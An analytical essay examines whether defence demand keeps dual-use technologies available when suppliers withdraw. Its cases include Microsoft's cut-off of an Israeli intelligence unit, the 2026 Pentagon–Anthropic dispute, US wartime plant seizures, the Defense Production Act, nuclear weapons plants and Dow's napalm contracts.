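# Whether state defence demand keeps a dual-use technology alive when firms withdraw

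## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Armed forces and intelligence services buy much of their technology from private companies, and much of it also has civilian uses, such as cloud storage, drones, satellite images and transcription software. Sometimes a supplier stops supplying a military customer because it cannot accept how the customer is using its product. The usual reply is that another supplier will take the contract and nothing will change. People said this about napalm during the Vietnam War, and again in 2026 during a dispute between the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. The later dispute raised a further question because the government threatened to compel the company as well as to replace it.

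In a simpler case from the year before, Microsoft cut off some cloud-storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli Ministry of Defence on 25 September 2025. Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and that an internal review had found evidence for parts of a report in The Guardian. The newspaper had alleged in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, cites intelligence sources from the Guardian's investigation who said the unit had turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to store so many calls. By July 2025, about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli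 military data was stored on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

The unit responded almost immediately. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to move the recordings to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*. Unnamed military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had backed up the data before losing access and that the army's operational capabilities were undamaged. If the officials were right, Microsoft lost some business but the surveillance continued.

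That reply contains three claims: the state's demand continues, another supplier can meet it, and the outcome is therefore the same. The evidence for them in the Israeli case is uneven. Continued demand is hardly in doubt, since nobody reported that the unit had lost interest in its recordings. A substitute supplier was at least plausible. Amazon and Google had held the Israeli government's main cloud contract, called Nimbus, since 2021, and by May 2026 defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to the two companies, according to unattributed estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. But neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered CBS News's questions about a transfer, and Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions the plan only as something the press had reported. The claim of an unchanged outcome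 has little support beyond the word of officials who had every reason to play down a loss. None of these accounts compares what the unit could do with its recordings before and after the cut-off.

Demand can also continue when no substitute is ready. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon had cleared for classified settings. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, later described its leaders' alarm on realising that they might depend on one software provider "without another alternative". President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and the military kept using Claude in its war on Iran in the meantime.

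Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, argue by contrast that the Pentagon could easily find a replacement. They say that the leading models perform about equally well, and that users prefer the best model to the second or even the tenth best only about six times in ten. If every large technology company refused, the Pentagon could still use the dozens of openly published models that it has already deployed. This is good evidence that AI models in general are becoming interchangeable, but weaker evidence about a particular model inside a military network, where clearance and installation take time. Michael conceded that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, partly because its rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside their customers.

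Whether a firm ought to refuse is a separate question. A firm might reason that its refusal would change nothing because someone else would do the same work. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument, and they disagree about whether it excuses anyone even when its factual claims are true.

### Dual-use technology and four kinds of withdrawal

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. US procurement law, as published on GovInfo, applies the term to products, services, standards and processes "capable of meeting requirements for military and nonmilitary applications". The European Union's 2021 export rules also cover items with both civil and military uses, expressly including software, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. Both definitions depend on what a thing can do, regardless of what its maker intended. A firm can therefore leave the military market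 and keep selling the same product to hospitals and banks, whose purchases sustain the skills and production lines.

Withdrawal is a supplier's decision to stop supplying, and it takes four forms. A firm may refuse a use, as Anthropic did when it barred Claude from mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons but offered it to the Pentagon for other work. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes both restrictions. A firm may also refuse a customer, as when a drone maker sells to farmers and surveyors but to no army. It may end a product, as when a chemical company shuts the only line that makes a weapon ingredient and keeps the rest of its business. Or it may close down, as when a laboratory's founders dissolve it so that it cannot work for an army.

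Real decisions do not always fit one of these forms. In October 2018 Google declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would align with its AI principles and that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications, according to Fox Business's *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. Google refused this contract but continued to supply cloud services to the US government in other areas. Amazon and a handful of other large firms remained in the competition, according to *Google drops out of bidding for massive Pentagon cloud contract* (2018).

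News coverage tends to make a withdrawal sound wider than it is. Microsoft refused to allow a particular use of its technology and acted against one unit of the Israeli military. A spokesperson told reporters that the "vast majority" of the company's contract with the military remained intact (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft never withdrew entirely, so the question of whether Israel's army could manage without it is hypothetical.

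The form of a withdrawal also determines what the state can still obtain. When a firm refuses a particular use, the state usually still has the product, and only the contract or a technical barrier prevents that use. When a firm closes down, it has no more products to sell, but a government can bid for its machines and patents and try to hire its former employees.

### What it means for a capability to persist

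In the broadest sense, a capability persists if the state can still get it after the supplier has left. That is a low standard. It matters just as much how good the capability is, when it arrives, what it costs and on what terms the state may use it.

Suppose a navy rents a program that finds ships and boats in satellite images. Its maker, company A, learns that the navy is using the program to find refugee boats and turn them back, and ends the contract. The navy replaces company A with company B, a foreign firm whose export licence limits what its customers may do.

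| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the navy have such a program? | Yes | Yes |
| Vessels found, out of every 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Date of service | Already running | 18 months after A leaves |
| Price per year | $10 million | $25 million |
| Permitted use | Any lawful purpose | Tracking warships only |

The withdrawal changed every row except the top one. The navy went a year and a half without the program, now pays $15 million a year more for a worse one, and is no longer allowed to use the program on refugee boats. Company A objected to one use, so the bottom row may be the only one that matters to it.

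A withdrawal can also weaken the terms that limit how a capability is used, while leaving the capability itself unchanged. Globes reports that Amazon and Google are believed to have signed agreements that let the Israeli government collect data more freely than Microsoft's terms do, and that make it hard for the two companies to cancel unilaterally. If that is right, Microsoft's refusal pushed the ministry towards suppliers with less power to object next time.

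Company B's program should be compared with the one company A would have been supplying by then had it stayed, and a good supplier would have improved its product over eighteen months. A gap of that length does a navy little harm in a quiet period but perhaps a great deal in a war. Displacement here means that the contract moves to another supplier and the buyer gets much the same thing on all of these measures.

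### How a defence ministry differs from other customers

The main reason to take the "someone else" reply more seriously in defence than elsewhere is that a defence ministry might, in effect, build new production capacity when a supplier withdraws. Ordinary consumers don't do this. When a maker of kitchen knives leaves the market, its customers buy another brand or do without.

A defence ministry is often the only significant buyer of a given military product in its country, so it can bargain with every possible supplier at once. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, it was also negotiating with three other leading AI developers over the terms for military use of their models, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Michael said afterwards that he wanted all of the companies, on identical terms, because he needed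 redundancy. Few ordinary customers will pay for several versions of a product in case one supplier withdraws.

A state can also fund and own capacity that no private investor would finance. Twentieth-century governments, for example, ran their own weapons plants. The nearest equivalent in AI so far is more modest. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that engineers were bringing several models into "government-owned environments", as eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* reported. Berger expects more of this, writing that if companies make a habit of cutting off security agencies, the agencies may start to avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. A firm's withdrawal can therefore increase demand for capacity that no firm can withdraw.

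Secrecy protects military demand because a supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product will withdraw late, if at all. Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from looking at what the Israeli ministry stored, and Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not obtain. Unit 8200 had reportedly been using Azure for its recordings since 2022, about three years before the cut-off.

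The state makes laws as well as purchases, so it can order a firm to supply it and punish one that declines. After the talks with Anthropic failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a procurement order that excludes a supplier's products from defence contracts. Sanders and Schneier see nothing wrong with a ministry demanding products fit for war and buying elsewhere if it cannot get them. They object only to the Pentagon's threats.

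When a product has a single buyer, demand ends if that buyer loses interest, because there are no other customers to keep the product going. The number of capable suppliers also matters, since a ministry can use competition to get better terms much more easily with twenty firms than with two.

### Weights, compute and research staff

An AI model like Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers. To make one, a developer has a program guess the next word in a passage of text, compare the guess with the real word and adjust its numbers slightly to improve later guesses. The program repeats this across an enormous quantity of text, and further training then shapes how the model answers requests. The final numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware and software can run the model, and every copy works equally well.

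Compute means the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power they use. Developers need it to train a model and to run it. The research staff are the people who know how to train the next model and how to find out why the current one behaves in unintended ways. Weights do not change after training stops, so a government with the weights but no research staff would have a product that slowly goes out of date.

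These differences determine how much a developer can take back. A firm that keeps the weights on its own servers and provides access over a network can cut off a customer within minutes, while one that has published its weights cannot recall them. A copy inside a customer's secure systems is an intermediate case. The developer can withhold the next version, but its control over the current one is harder to establish, and two American courts have taken different views of it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology works, according to Mondaq. A month later an appeals court in Washington held that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

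The appeals judges relied on the fact, which Anthropic admits, that it trains restrictions into the model as well as writing them into contracts. A government that broke the contract would still have a model that declines certain tasks. Removing those restrictions would require retraining the model, which takes compute and expertise.

### Buying, compelling and seizing

One of the three ways a government can get a privately owned technology is to buy it, which leaves either side free to walk away. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, said in response to the Pentagon's professed security worries that it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*).

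Compulsion is a state order that forces a firm to supply while the firm keeps its property. The law at issue in 2026 was the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president put defence orders ahead of others. Sanders and Schneier thought it might force Anthropic to drop contract terms the Pentagon had earlier accepted, or even to remove safeguards from the model. They also noted that the government's two threats contradicted each other, since it proposed both to exclude the company as a danger and to compel it to supply its product as a necessity.

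Seizure goes further, because the state takes possession or direct control of a firm's assets, with or without compensation, and the owners no longer decide what happens to them. For an AI developer, those assets would be its model weights, compute and research records. Staff are harder to seize because they can resign. Even without a seizure, a senior robotics engineer left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, within days of its agreement with the Pentagon, citing concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some writers use "soft nationalization" for a slower process in which the state tightens its control through contracts, rules and oversight without changing who owns the firm.

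The risk of seizure depends on the earlier questions about demand and supply. If a state still wants a capability and can buy it elsewhere on acceptable terms, it has little reason to seize a firm's property and face the litigation and resignations that would follow. If it cannot buy the capability elsewhere, it must wait, build its own, go without or seize the firm's. A refusal does most to deny the state a capability when there is no good substitute, which is also when the state has the strongest motive to override the refusal. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic after Pentagon leaders had realised how much they depended on a single supplier.

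## 1918–1992: seized factories and state-owned weapons plants

The US government seized private arms factories in both world wars, mostly to keep production going during disputes between owners and workers. It seldom seized a factory because the owner had refused to sell. After 1945 the government came to rely on nuclear weapons plants that it owned and hired companies to run, so it would still have the factory if a company left.

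### Three wartime seizures

In 1918 Smith & Wesson, a gunmaker in Springfield, Massachusetts, was supplying revolvers to the army. It made its workers promise not to join a union and dismissed some who did. The National War Labor Board, which President Woodrow Wilson had set up that spring to settle industrial disputes, ruled against the company, which refused to accept the decision. Wilson then approved a takeover of the plant. He had also condemned a strike by other war workers as disloyal, and the New Zealand Herald's *Disloyal Strikers* (1918) presented the takeover as proof that he would be equally hard on employers.

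His legal power came from the National Defense Act of 1916, which let the president place compulsory orders with manufacturers in wartime and seize the plants of any that refused. A government-backed corporation, the National Operating Company, took control on 13 September 1918. Output seems to have changed little, but the evidence is thin. A contributor to a collectors' forum thread, *S&W 1917 vs. Colt 1917*, drew that conclusion from army delivery reports. The new managers had little time to make a difference, because the armistice came two months later and the government then gave the plant back.

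The US navy seized the factories of Brewster Aeronautical, one of its aircraft suppliers, in 1942 because the company was behind on its orders. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the seizure on 18 April under his general authority as president and commander-in-chief. According to the encyclopedia article *Brewster Aeronautical Corporation*, the navy put George Westervelt, a former head of its own aircraft factory, in charge and appointed a new board in mid-May. On 20 May, Roosevelt ordered the navy to give up the three plants because he now expected the company to run them "in a manner consistent with the war effort", as the Wanganui Chronicle's *Under Private Operation* (1942) reported.

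He was too optimistic. Brewster was still behind schedule a year later, when it received another set of directors under the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser, and it stayed behind under him. *History of NADC, 1941-1980*, a history of the naval research centre at Brewster's former Pennsylvania site, also describes a slowdown by workers in 1942 and a four-day strike in August 1943. The aircraft were also poor. Brewster was building the Corsair, a fighter designed by Vought, and several of Brewster's Corsairs lost their wings because of bad fittings. None reached a front-line unit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Lackluster Performance, Part II* (2017). The navy cancelled the contract on 1 July 1944, and the company dissolved in April 1946.

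The navy could drop Brewster because Vought and Goodyear were building the same fighter. The navy had controlled the company's buildings and board for a month, but that was not enough to turn a badly run manufacturer into a good one. A longer occupation might have done more, although the company's problems were serious.

S.A. Woods, a machinery company in South Boston that had turned to war production, rejected an order of 1 August 1942 from the new National War Labor Board in a dispute over its contract with a union. Roosevelt had created the board after Pearl Harbor on the model of the earlier one. Under his *Executive Order 9225* (1942), the army took the plant on 19 August, again on the president's general authority. HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston* describes the long struggle that followed between the company's cantankerous president and the young major sent to replace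 him.

Brewster's owners got their plants back within weeks, but the army held S.A. Woods for the rest of the war. Roosevelt had promised to return the plant once he was satisfied that its owners would run it consistently with the war effort. He set no level of output as a condition, so the army had a reason to stay even if production was going well. The seizure solved the government's immediate problem, an employer's defiance of the board in wartime, but it provides little evidence about whether soldiers manage factories better than their owners do.

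### How common seizures were, and why they happened

The number of wartime seizures depends on whether one counts orders or businesses. In August 1944 a single order, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9466* (1944), covered 99 machine shops in the San Francisco area, and the navy had taken five others a few days before, according to Papers Past's *Go-Slow Machine Shops*. The machinists' union had told its members not to work more than 48 hours a week, in defiance of the labour board. One overtime dispute in one city therefore accounts for a large part of the total if one counts businesses.

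Labour disputes caused most of the seizures on either count. Six months before Pearl Harbor, the army took over a California aircraft factory during a strike, under Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8773* (1941). Later that year Roosevelt seized the plants of a company that had not followed a mediation board's recommendation to take back its strikers. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*, the army ran that company for about two months in 1944, until it thought managers and workers could cooperate again. Of the wartime seizures described here, only Brewster's began with something other than a labour dispute. These cases are a selection, so they cannot give an overall percentage, but they show that the typical seizure did not involve a company objecting to how the military used its product.

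The Smith–Connally Act, passed over Roosevelt's veto in June 1943, gave the practice a firmer legal basis by expressly allowing him to seize plants where a labour dispute threatened war production. The best-known seizure after that was of Montgomery Ward, a retailer whose chairman, Sewell Avery, had refused a new union contract despite orders from the labour board, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. Although the company was not an arms manufacturer, the attorney general, Francis Biddle, told Roosevelt that the seizure was lawful, because modern war depended on a stable civilian economy and the president's powers included reasonable steps to prevent disturbances that could seriously interfere with it. Lawfare, a legal website, calls this a sweeping view of executive power.

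Under the 1916 act, the government could seize a plant even if its owner had simply refused to fill military orders, and Congress put a similar power into the conscription law of 1940. Few manufacturers tested these powers, probably because the government was offering to buy nearly everything they could make. The record is therefore better evidence of how readily a wartime president would seize a factory than of how often suppliers refused on principle.

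### Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer

Biddle's argument failed to justify a seizure in 1952, during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union was about to strike, and on 8 April President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government, and the workers kept working. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*.

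Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, reasoned that a president's power to take property had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that those conditions had not been met and complained that one of the procedures was too slow for a crisis. In 1947 Congress had also decided against giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Black thought that Truman's authority as commander-in-chief did not extend to steel mills at home.

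Later courts have relied more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions according to what Congress had done:

- When Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is at its greatest, because he can add whatever Congress may grant to whatever the Constitution gives him.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events as much as on legal theory.
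- When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he must rely on his own constitutional powers alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other ways of dealing with the problem and Truman had not used them. As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended the seizure of the aircraft factory in California. In 1952 he declined to treat it as a precedent, noting that the aircraft company had been under direct contract to supply the government and the steel companies were not.

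*Youngstown* forbids a president to seize private industry without authority from Congress, but it does not forbid all seizures. If Truman had taken the mills under a statute and followed its procedure, he would have been in Jackson's first group and on much stronger ground, and the owners' main claim would have been for compensation. When the ruling returned the mills to their owners, the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

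### What the Defense Production Act still allows

The statutes Truman had declined to use included the Defense Production Act, then two years old. The second of its seven original titles allowed the government to requisition property. Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with those on wages and prices, labour disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The remaining titles let the government direct and pay private producers but give it no general power to take their plants.

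Three titles of the Defense Production Act survive, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Title I lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work, and to allocate scarce materials. Title III allows loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy, which can persuade a company to build capacity that would otherwise be unprofitable. Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers, including one that lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies.

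Commerce Department regulations give a company only a few grounds for refusing a priority order. It must reject a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. It may refuse the order if it does not supply the product or if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale and payment. It may not charge the military more than other customers or impose harsher terms on it. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

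These rules most constrain a supplier that stays in business and tries to choose its customers. A drone maker that sells to farmers cannot lawfully refuse a priority order from the army for the same drone, but a company that has discontinued a product can reply that it no longer supplies it. It is less clear whether a limit on how customers use a product counts as a regular term of sale, a question that arose again over AI models in 2026.

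The president can issue a priority order whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough without causing real hardship to civilian buyers. A bill before Congress would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House committee in charge of the act approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, the Congressional Research Service reports.

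Presidents have recently made heavy use of Title III funding. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the act since the 2020 budget year, most of it for the pandemic. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for 2027, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties now use the act to subsidise favoured industries under a widening definition of national defence. Title III money could also pay for a substitute when a supplier withdraws, if the government can wait for the new factory.

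The act remains in force in late 2026, but most of it is due to expire on 11 December. Congress extended the previous expiry date of 30 September in a stopgap spending law (text on GovInfo), which President Trump signed on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). A few provisions have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that includes the whole of the first Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025.

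After a lapse, the government could still rely on the other statute that Truman declined to use, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. It lets the president place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a plant's owner refuses, the government may take possession of the plant and run it. This is close to the power that Wilson had in 1918, and a president who met the section's conditions would be acting with the consent of Congress. However, no comparable authority covers everything the military might want, and Section 18 would be hard to apply to a general-purpose commercial product because it is limited to goods authorised exclusively for the armed forces.

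### Plants that the government owned

A government agency bought the land for Brewster's Pennsylvania factory, taxpayers paid for the buildings and runways, and Brewster leased the property back, according to *The Brewster name lives again!* on Warbird Forum, an enthusiast's website. The page describes such deals as fairly common in 1941. When the company failed, the navy kept the site and used it for aviation research.

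A government-owned, contractor-operated plant takes this arrangement further. The state owns the land, the buildings and the machinery, and usually the materials and designs as well. It hires a company to manage the work and reimburses its costs, sometimes with a fee on top. The company employs the staff, but most of them stay when the contract changes hands and simply get a new employer. In the nuclear weapons programme, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made government ownership of plutonium and the plants that produced it a legal requirement, so a departing operator had almost nothing to take away. The main changes of operator at three of these sites were:

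| Site | Work | Outgoing operator | Incoming operator | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | DuPont | General Electric | 1 September 1946 |
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Making plutonium weapon cores | Dow Chemical | Rockwell | 1 July 1975 |
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Making plutonium weapon cores | Rockwell | EG&G | 1 January 1990 |
| Sandia, New Mexico | Engineering the non-nuclear parts of weapons | AT&T | Martin Marietta | 1 October 1993 |

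DuPont came closest to leaving for reasons of conscience, or at least of reputation. In the 1930s a Senate inquiry had examined its profits from gunpowder in the First World War, and critics had called the company a merchant of death. In 1942 DuPont agreed to build and run Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, on the understanding that it would leave after the war. General Electric replaced it and in return received a government-funded nuclear laboratory in New York State. The reactors, the chemical plants and most of the workforce stayed at Hanford, but the site lost the DuPont engineers who had designed the plants and knew them best.

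Hanford's plutonium output fell in 1946, mainly because radiation was making the graphite in the reactors swell. Engineers shut down the oldest reactor in March to save it for later use, nearly six months before General Electric replaced DuPont, and restarted it in 1948. DuPont had left the business because of concerns about its reputation, but it returned in 1950 when Truman asked it to build a second plutonium complex, at Savannah River in South Carolina. It ran that site until 1989.

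The University of California ran Sandia at first but thought weapons engineering was unsuitable work for a university. In 1949 Truman asked AT&T, the national telephone company, to take over as a public service, and AT&T ran the laboratory without a fee for nearly 44 years. In 1992 it decided not to renew the contract. By then a 1984 court settlement had broken up its telephone monopoly, and it faced competitors. Sandia's staff, buildings and president, Albert Narath, remained in place under Martin Marietta, but the laboratory lost a manager that charged no fee and its close ties to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, which had supplied some of Sandia's leaders.

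Both handovers were almost entirely displacement. The government kept the capability and controlled its use as before, though it had to pay more at Sandia and lost some expertise at Hanford. But both companies left on good terms and with plenty of notice, and neither took its staff with it or tried to stop the work. The two cases therefore cannot show how a state-owned plant would cope if its operator left overnight and the employees went too.

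### Why Rocky Flats stopped making weapon cores

Rocky Flats, near Denver, was the main American source of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, for more than three decades. Dow ran the plant from the start and left in 1975, after serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969 and growing public anger about contamination around the site. Those troubles are a likely reason for the change of operator, though other companies left government plants that had no such history. Pit production continued under Rockwell.

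Rockwell's own departure had more to do with legal trouble. On 6 June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant for evidence of environmental crimes. In September Rockwell sued the Department of Energy, which owned the site, arguing that it could not carry out its contract without breaking environmental law. The department replaced Rockwell with EG&G, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten offences and paid an $18.5 million fine.

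The department halted plutonium work in late 1989 because of safety problems, including plutonium that had collected in the ventilation ducts. The change of operator was not the cause, since the work had already stopped when EG&G took over. The raid did not directly stop the work either, since production continued for several months afterwards. The raid probably made the safety problems harder to overlook, but the investigators were looking for illegal waste and had no power to decide whether the United States should keep making pits.

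The department meant the shutdown to be temporary and spent the next two years preparing to restart. Meanwhile the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 1992 President George H. W. Bush cancelled further production of the W88, a submarine missile warhead that was the last to need new pits from Rocky Flats. The department then gave up on restarting production and switched the site to cleaning up the contamination.

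Safety problems stopped the production line, and the fall in demand kept it from starting again. Even if the Cold War had gone on, the department might not have been able to reopen Rocky Flats, given the state of the buildings and the opposition in Colorado, but its handling of a reactor at Savannah River suggests it would have tried. The department shut that reactor for safety reasons in 1988, spent heavily on repairs and briefly restarted it in 1992, then put it on standby because the country no longer needed what it made. With strong demand for pits, the department would probably have repaired Rocky Flats or moved the work somewhere else.

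Demand for plutonium pits did return. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico made its first pit for the stockpile in 2007, and Congress later called for 80 a year by 2030. The government had owned everything at Rocky Flats in Colorado and had kept the designs and the plutonium, but it had dismantled the production line, and many of the people who knew how to run it had retired or moved on. Los Alamos did not complete the first certified pit for a new warhead, the W87-1, until October 2024, almost 35 years after Rocky Flats stopped production.

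## 1965–1975: napalm and the argument that someone else would do it

Napalm is petrol thickened into a jelly that sticks to whatever it lands on and burns longer than liquid fuel. Harvard chemists developed it for the US army in 1942. Napalm B, the version American forces dropped on Vietnam, was half polystyrene, a quarter benzene and a quarter petrol, according to the historian Robert Neer on HistoryNet. Seventeen American companies made polystyrene, a common plastic used in foam cups and packaging. One of them, Dow Chemical of Midland, Michigan, also ran the Rocky Flats weapons plant for the government.

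A company that already had polystyrene needed little else to make napalm B. In July 1965 United Technology Center, a Californian maker of napalm-mixing equipment, won an $11 million order for 100 million pounds of it. Dow and Witco Chemical won smaller contracts, worth up to $5 million each. Dow set up a mixing line at its factory in Torrance, near Los Angeles, and ten employees ran it.

### The protests and Dow's reasons for continuing

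United Technology Center met organised opposition first. In the spring of 1966 it arranged to lease land in the port of Redwood City, near San Francisco, for a plant that would fill bomb cases with napalm. Opponents collected 3,761 signatures for a local referendum, which required 2,416. City officials refused to accept the petition, a judge rejected the opponents' lawsuit largely on a technicality, and the plant opened.

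By late 1967 Dow was the only company still making napalm. EBSCO's reference article on Dow says the other manufacturers left because of protests and bad publicity, and MSU Press's page for *Growth Company*, a history of Dow, describes Dow as the only American company that did not back off. Both may overstate the effect of the protests, since United Technology Center had planned to run its Redwood City plant for just eight months and may have left because it had finished its order. But if the protests did drive the others away, Dow was the "someone else" who kept up the supply. Napalm use in Indochina rose from about 4,500 tons a month in 1966 to about 5,900 in 1968.

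The campaign against Dow concentrated on its campus recruiters, whom students could reach more easily than a factory. When police broke up a sit-in at the University of Wisconsin in October 1967, the fighting injured 75 protesters and 10 officers, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*. Harvard students kept a recruiter shut in an office for seven hours. Ned Brandt, Dow's public relations director at the time, recalled in an interview that there were 226 major campus disturbances over three years, but said the protests never seriously disrupted recruiting (Brandt and Bohning, 1992, *E.N. (Ned) Brandt*). The protests' clearest effect was to make Dow better known. Before them, 38 per cent of Americans recognised its name, and three years later more than 90 per cent did.

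Dow earned very little from napalm, although marchers in Midland chanted "Napalm burns, Dow earns" (Halstead, *Midland Anti-Napalm March*, 1966). In *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow* (1967), a public statement of the company's position, Dow's president, Herbert Doan, put the contract at around $5 million in 1966, less than half of one per cent of sales, and expected about half that share in 1967. Dow could have given up the contract at almost no cost. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970) that Dow's managers had repeatedly said they continued in spite of business considerations.

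Doan's main reason for making napalm was duty. He thought a company should make what soldiers needed in wartime if it could, and he trusted an elected government to look for the best solution to a hard problem. He rejected comparisons with the German industrialists tried at Nuremberg, and said Dow would stop supporting the government if despots took it over. He came closest to arguing that someone else would make napalm when he printed a letter from a soldier, who wrote that "the war would not end if companies such as yours suddenly refused". But Doan did not rest his case on that argument, because he believed the work was right.

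Some of Dow's shareholders tried to make it withdraw. In March 1968 the Medical Committee for Human Rights, a doctors' group that had been given a few shares, proposed that Dow sell napalm only to buyers who gave reasonable assurance that they would not use it on people. After Dow replied that choosing customers was a matter for management, the committee asked the company in 1969 to stop making napalm altogether. The doctors accepted that the Defense Production Act could override even a ban written into Dow's charter. Dow kept the proposal off the ballot until 1971, when it had made no napalm for almost two years. The proposal won less than 3 per cent of the vote, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Medical Committee for Human Rights* (1972).

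### Whether Dow withdrew in 1969

People often cite Dow as a company that gave in to protest. In *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, a local history of the episode, Propes writes that the company gave up the contract because of the bad publicity. TIME's *Dow Drops Napalm* could give the same impression, although it reported only that the contract had expired in May 1969 and that Dow had quietly stopped production.

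The Global Nonviolent Action Database instead says that Dow bid to go on making napalm and lost in June. It lists a New York Times report from that November headlined "Napalm Bid Lost, Dow Still Target". A company that has decided to stop does not normally bid for another contract, and Dow's board had voted to renew the previous one after hearing from anti-war speakers in May 1968. Dow may have bid high on purpose, to leave the business without appearing to give in, but only the bids themselves could show that. On the evidence, though, Dow lost the contract to a competitor, and the case should not count as a withdrawal.

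The new supplier was American Electric, of La Mirada, near Los Angeles. *Who Are the Mad Bombers?* (Newsreel, 1970) lists a $408,265 contract, dated 11 July 1969, for about 4.5 million pounds of napalm loaded into bomb cases. The price was roughly 9 cents a pound, compared with 11 cents in United Technology Center's 1965 order, though the two contracts may not have covered the same materials and work. A second contract in October, for complete firebombs, was worth $9.2 million. American Electric's subsidiary made the napalm in Long Beach, a short drive from Dow's plant. The protesters followed production there, and one of them lit a pan of napalm at a city council meeting and nearly burned down the city hall.

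American forces used more napalm in April 1972 than ever before, to try to stop a North Vietnamese offensive. The change of supplier was almost pure displacement, since it left them with the same weapon, apparently at no higher price and with no new limits on its use. The soldier's prediction was right about a single company, but nobody tested whether it would have held if all the polystyrene makers had refused.

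The United States stopped using napalm in the war when it withdrew in 1973. The navy stored its remaining napalm at Fallbrook in California for decades, and at one point it arranged for a contractor to separate the jelly and sell the petrol mixture and the polystyrene, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Napalm Stocks in Fallbrook Will Be Broken Down, Sold*. The protests probably influenced the rules of war more than they influenced the supply of napalm. A UN protocol of 1980 prohibited incendiary attacks on concentrations of civilians, and the United States ratified it in 2009. Neer thinks the protests helped turn public opinion against napalm.

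### George's job and Glover's bandits

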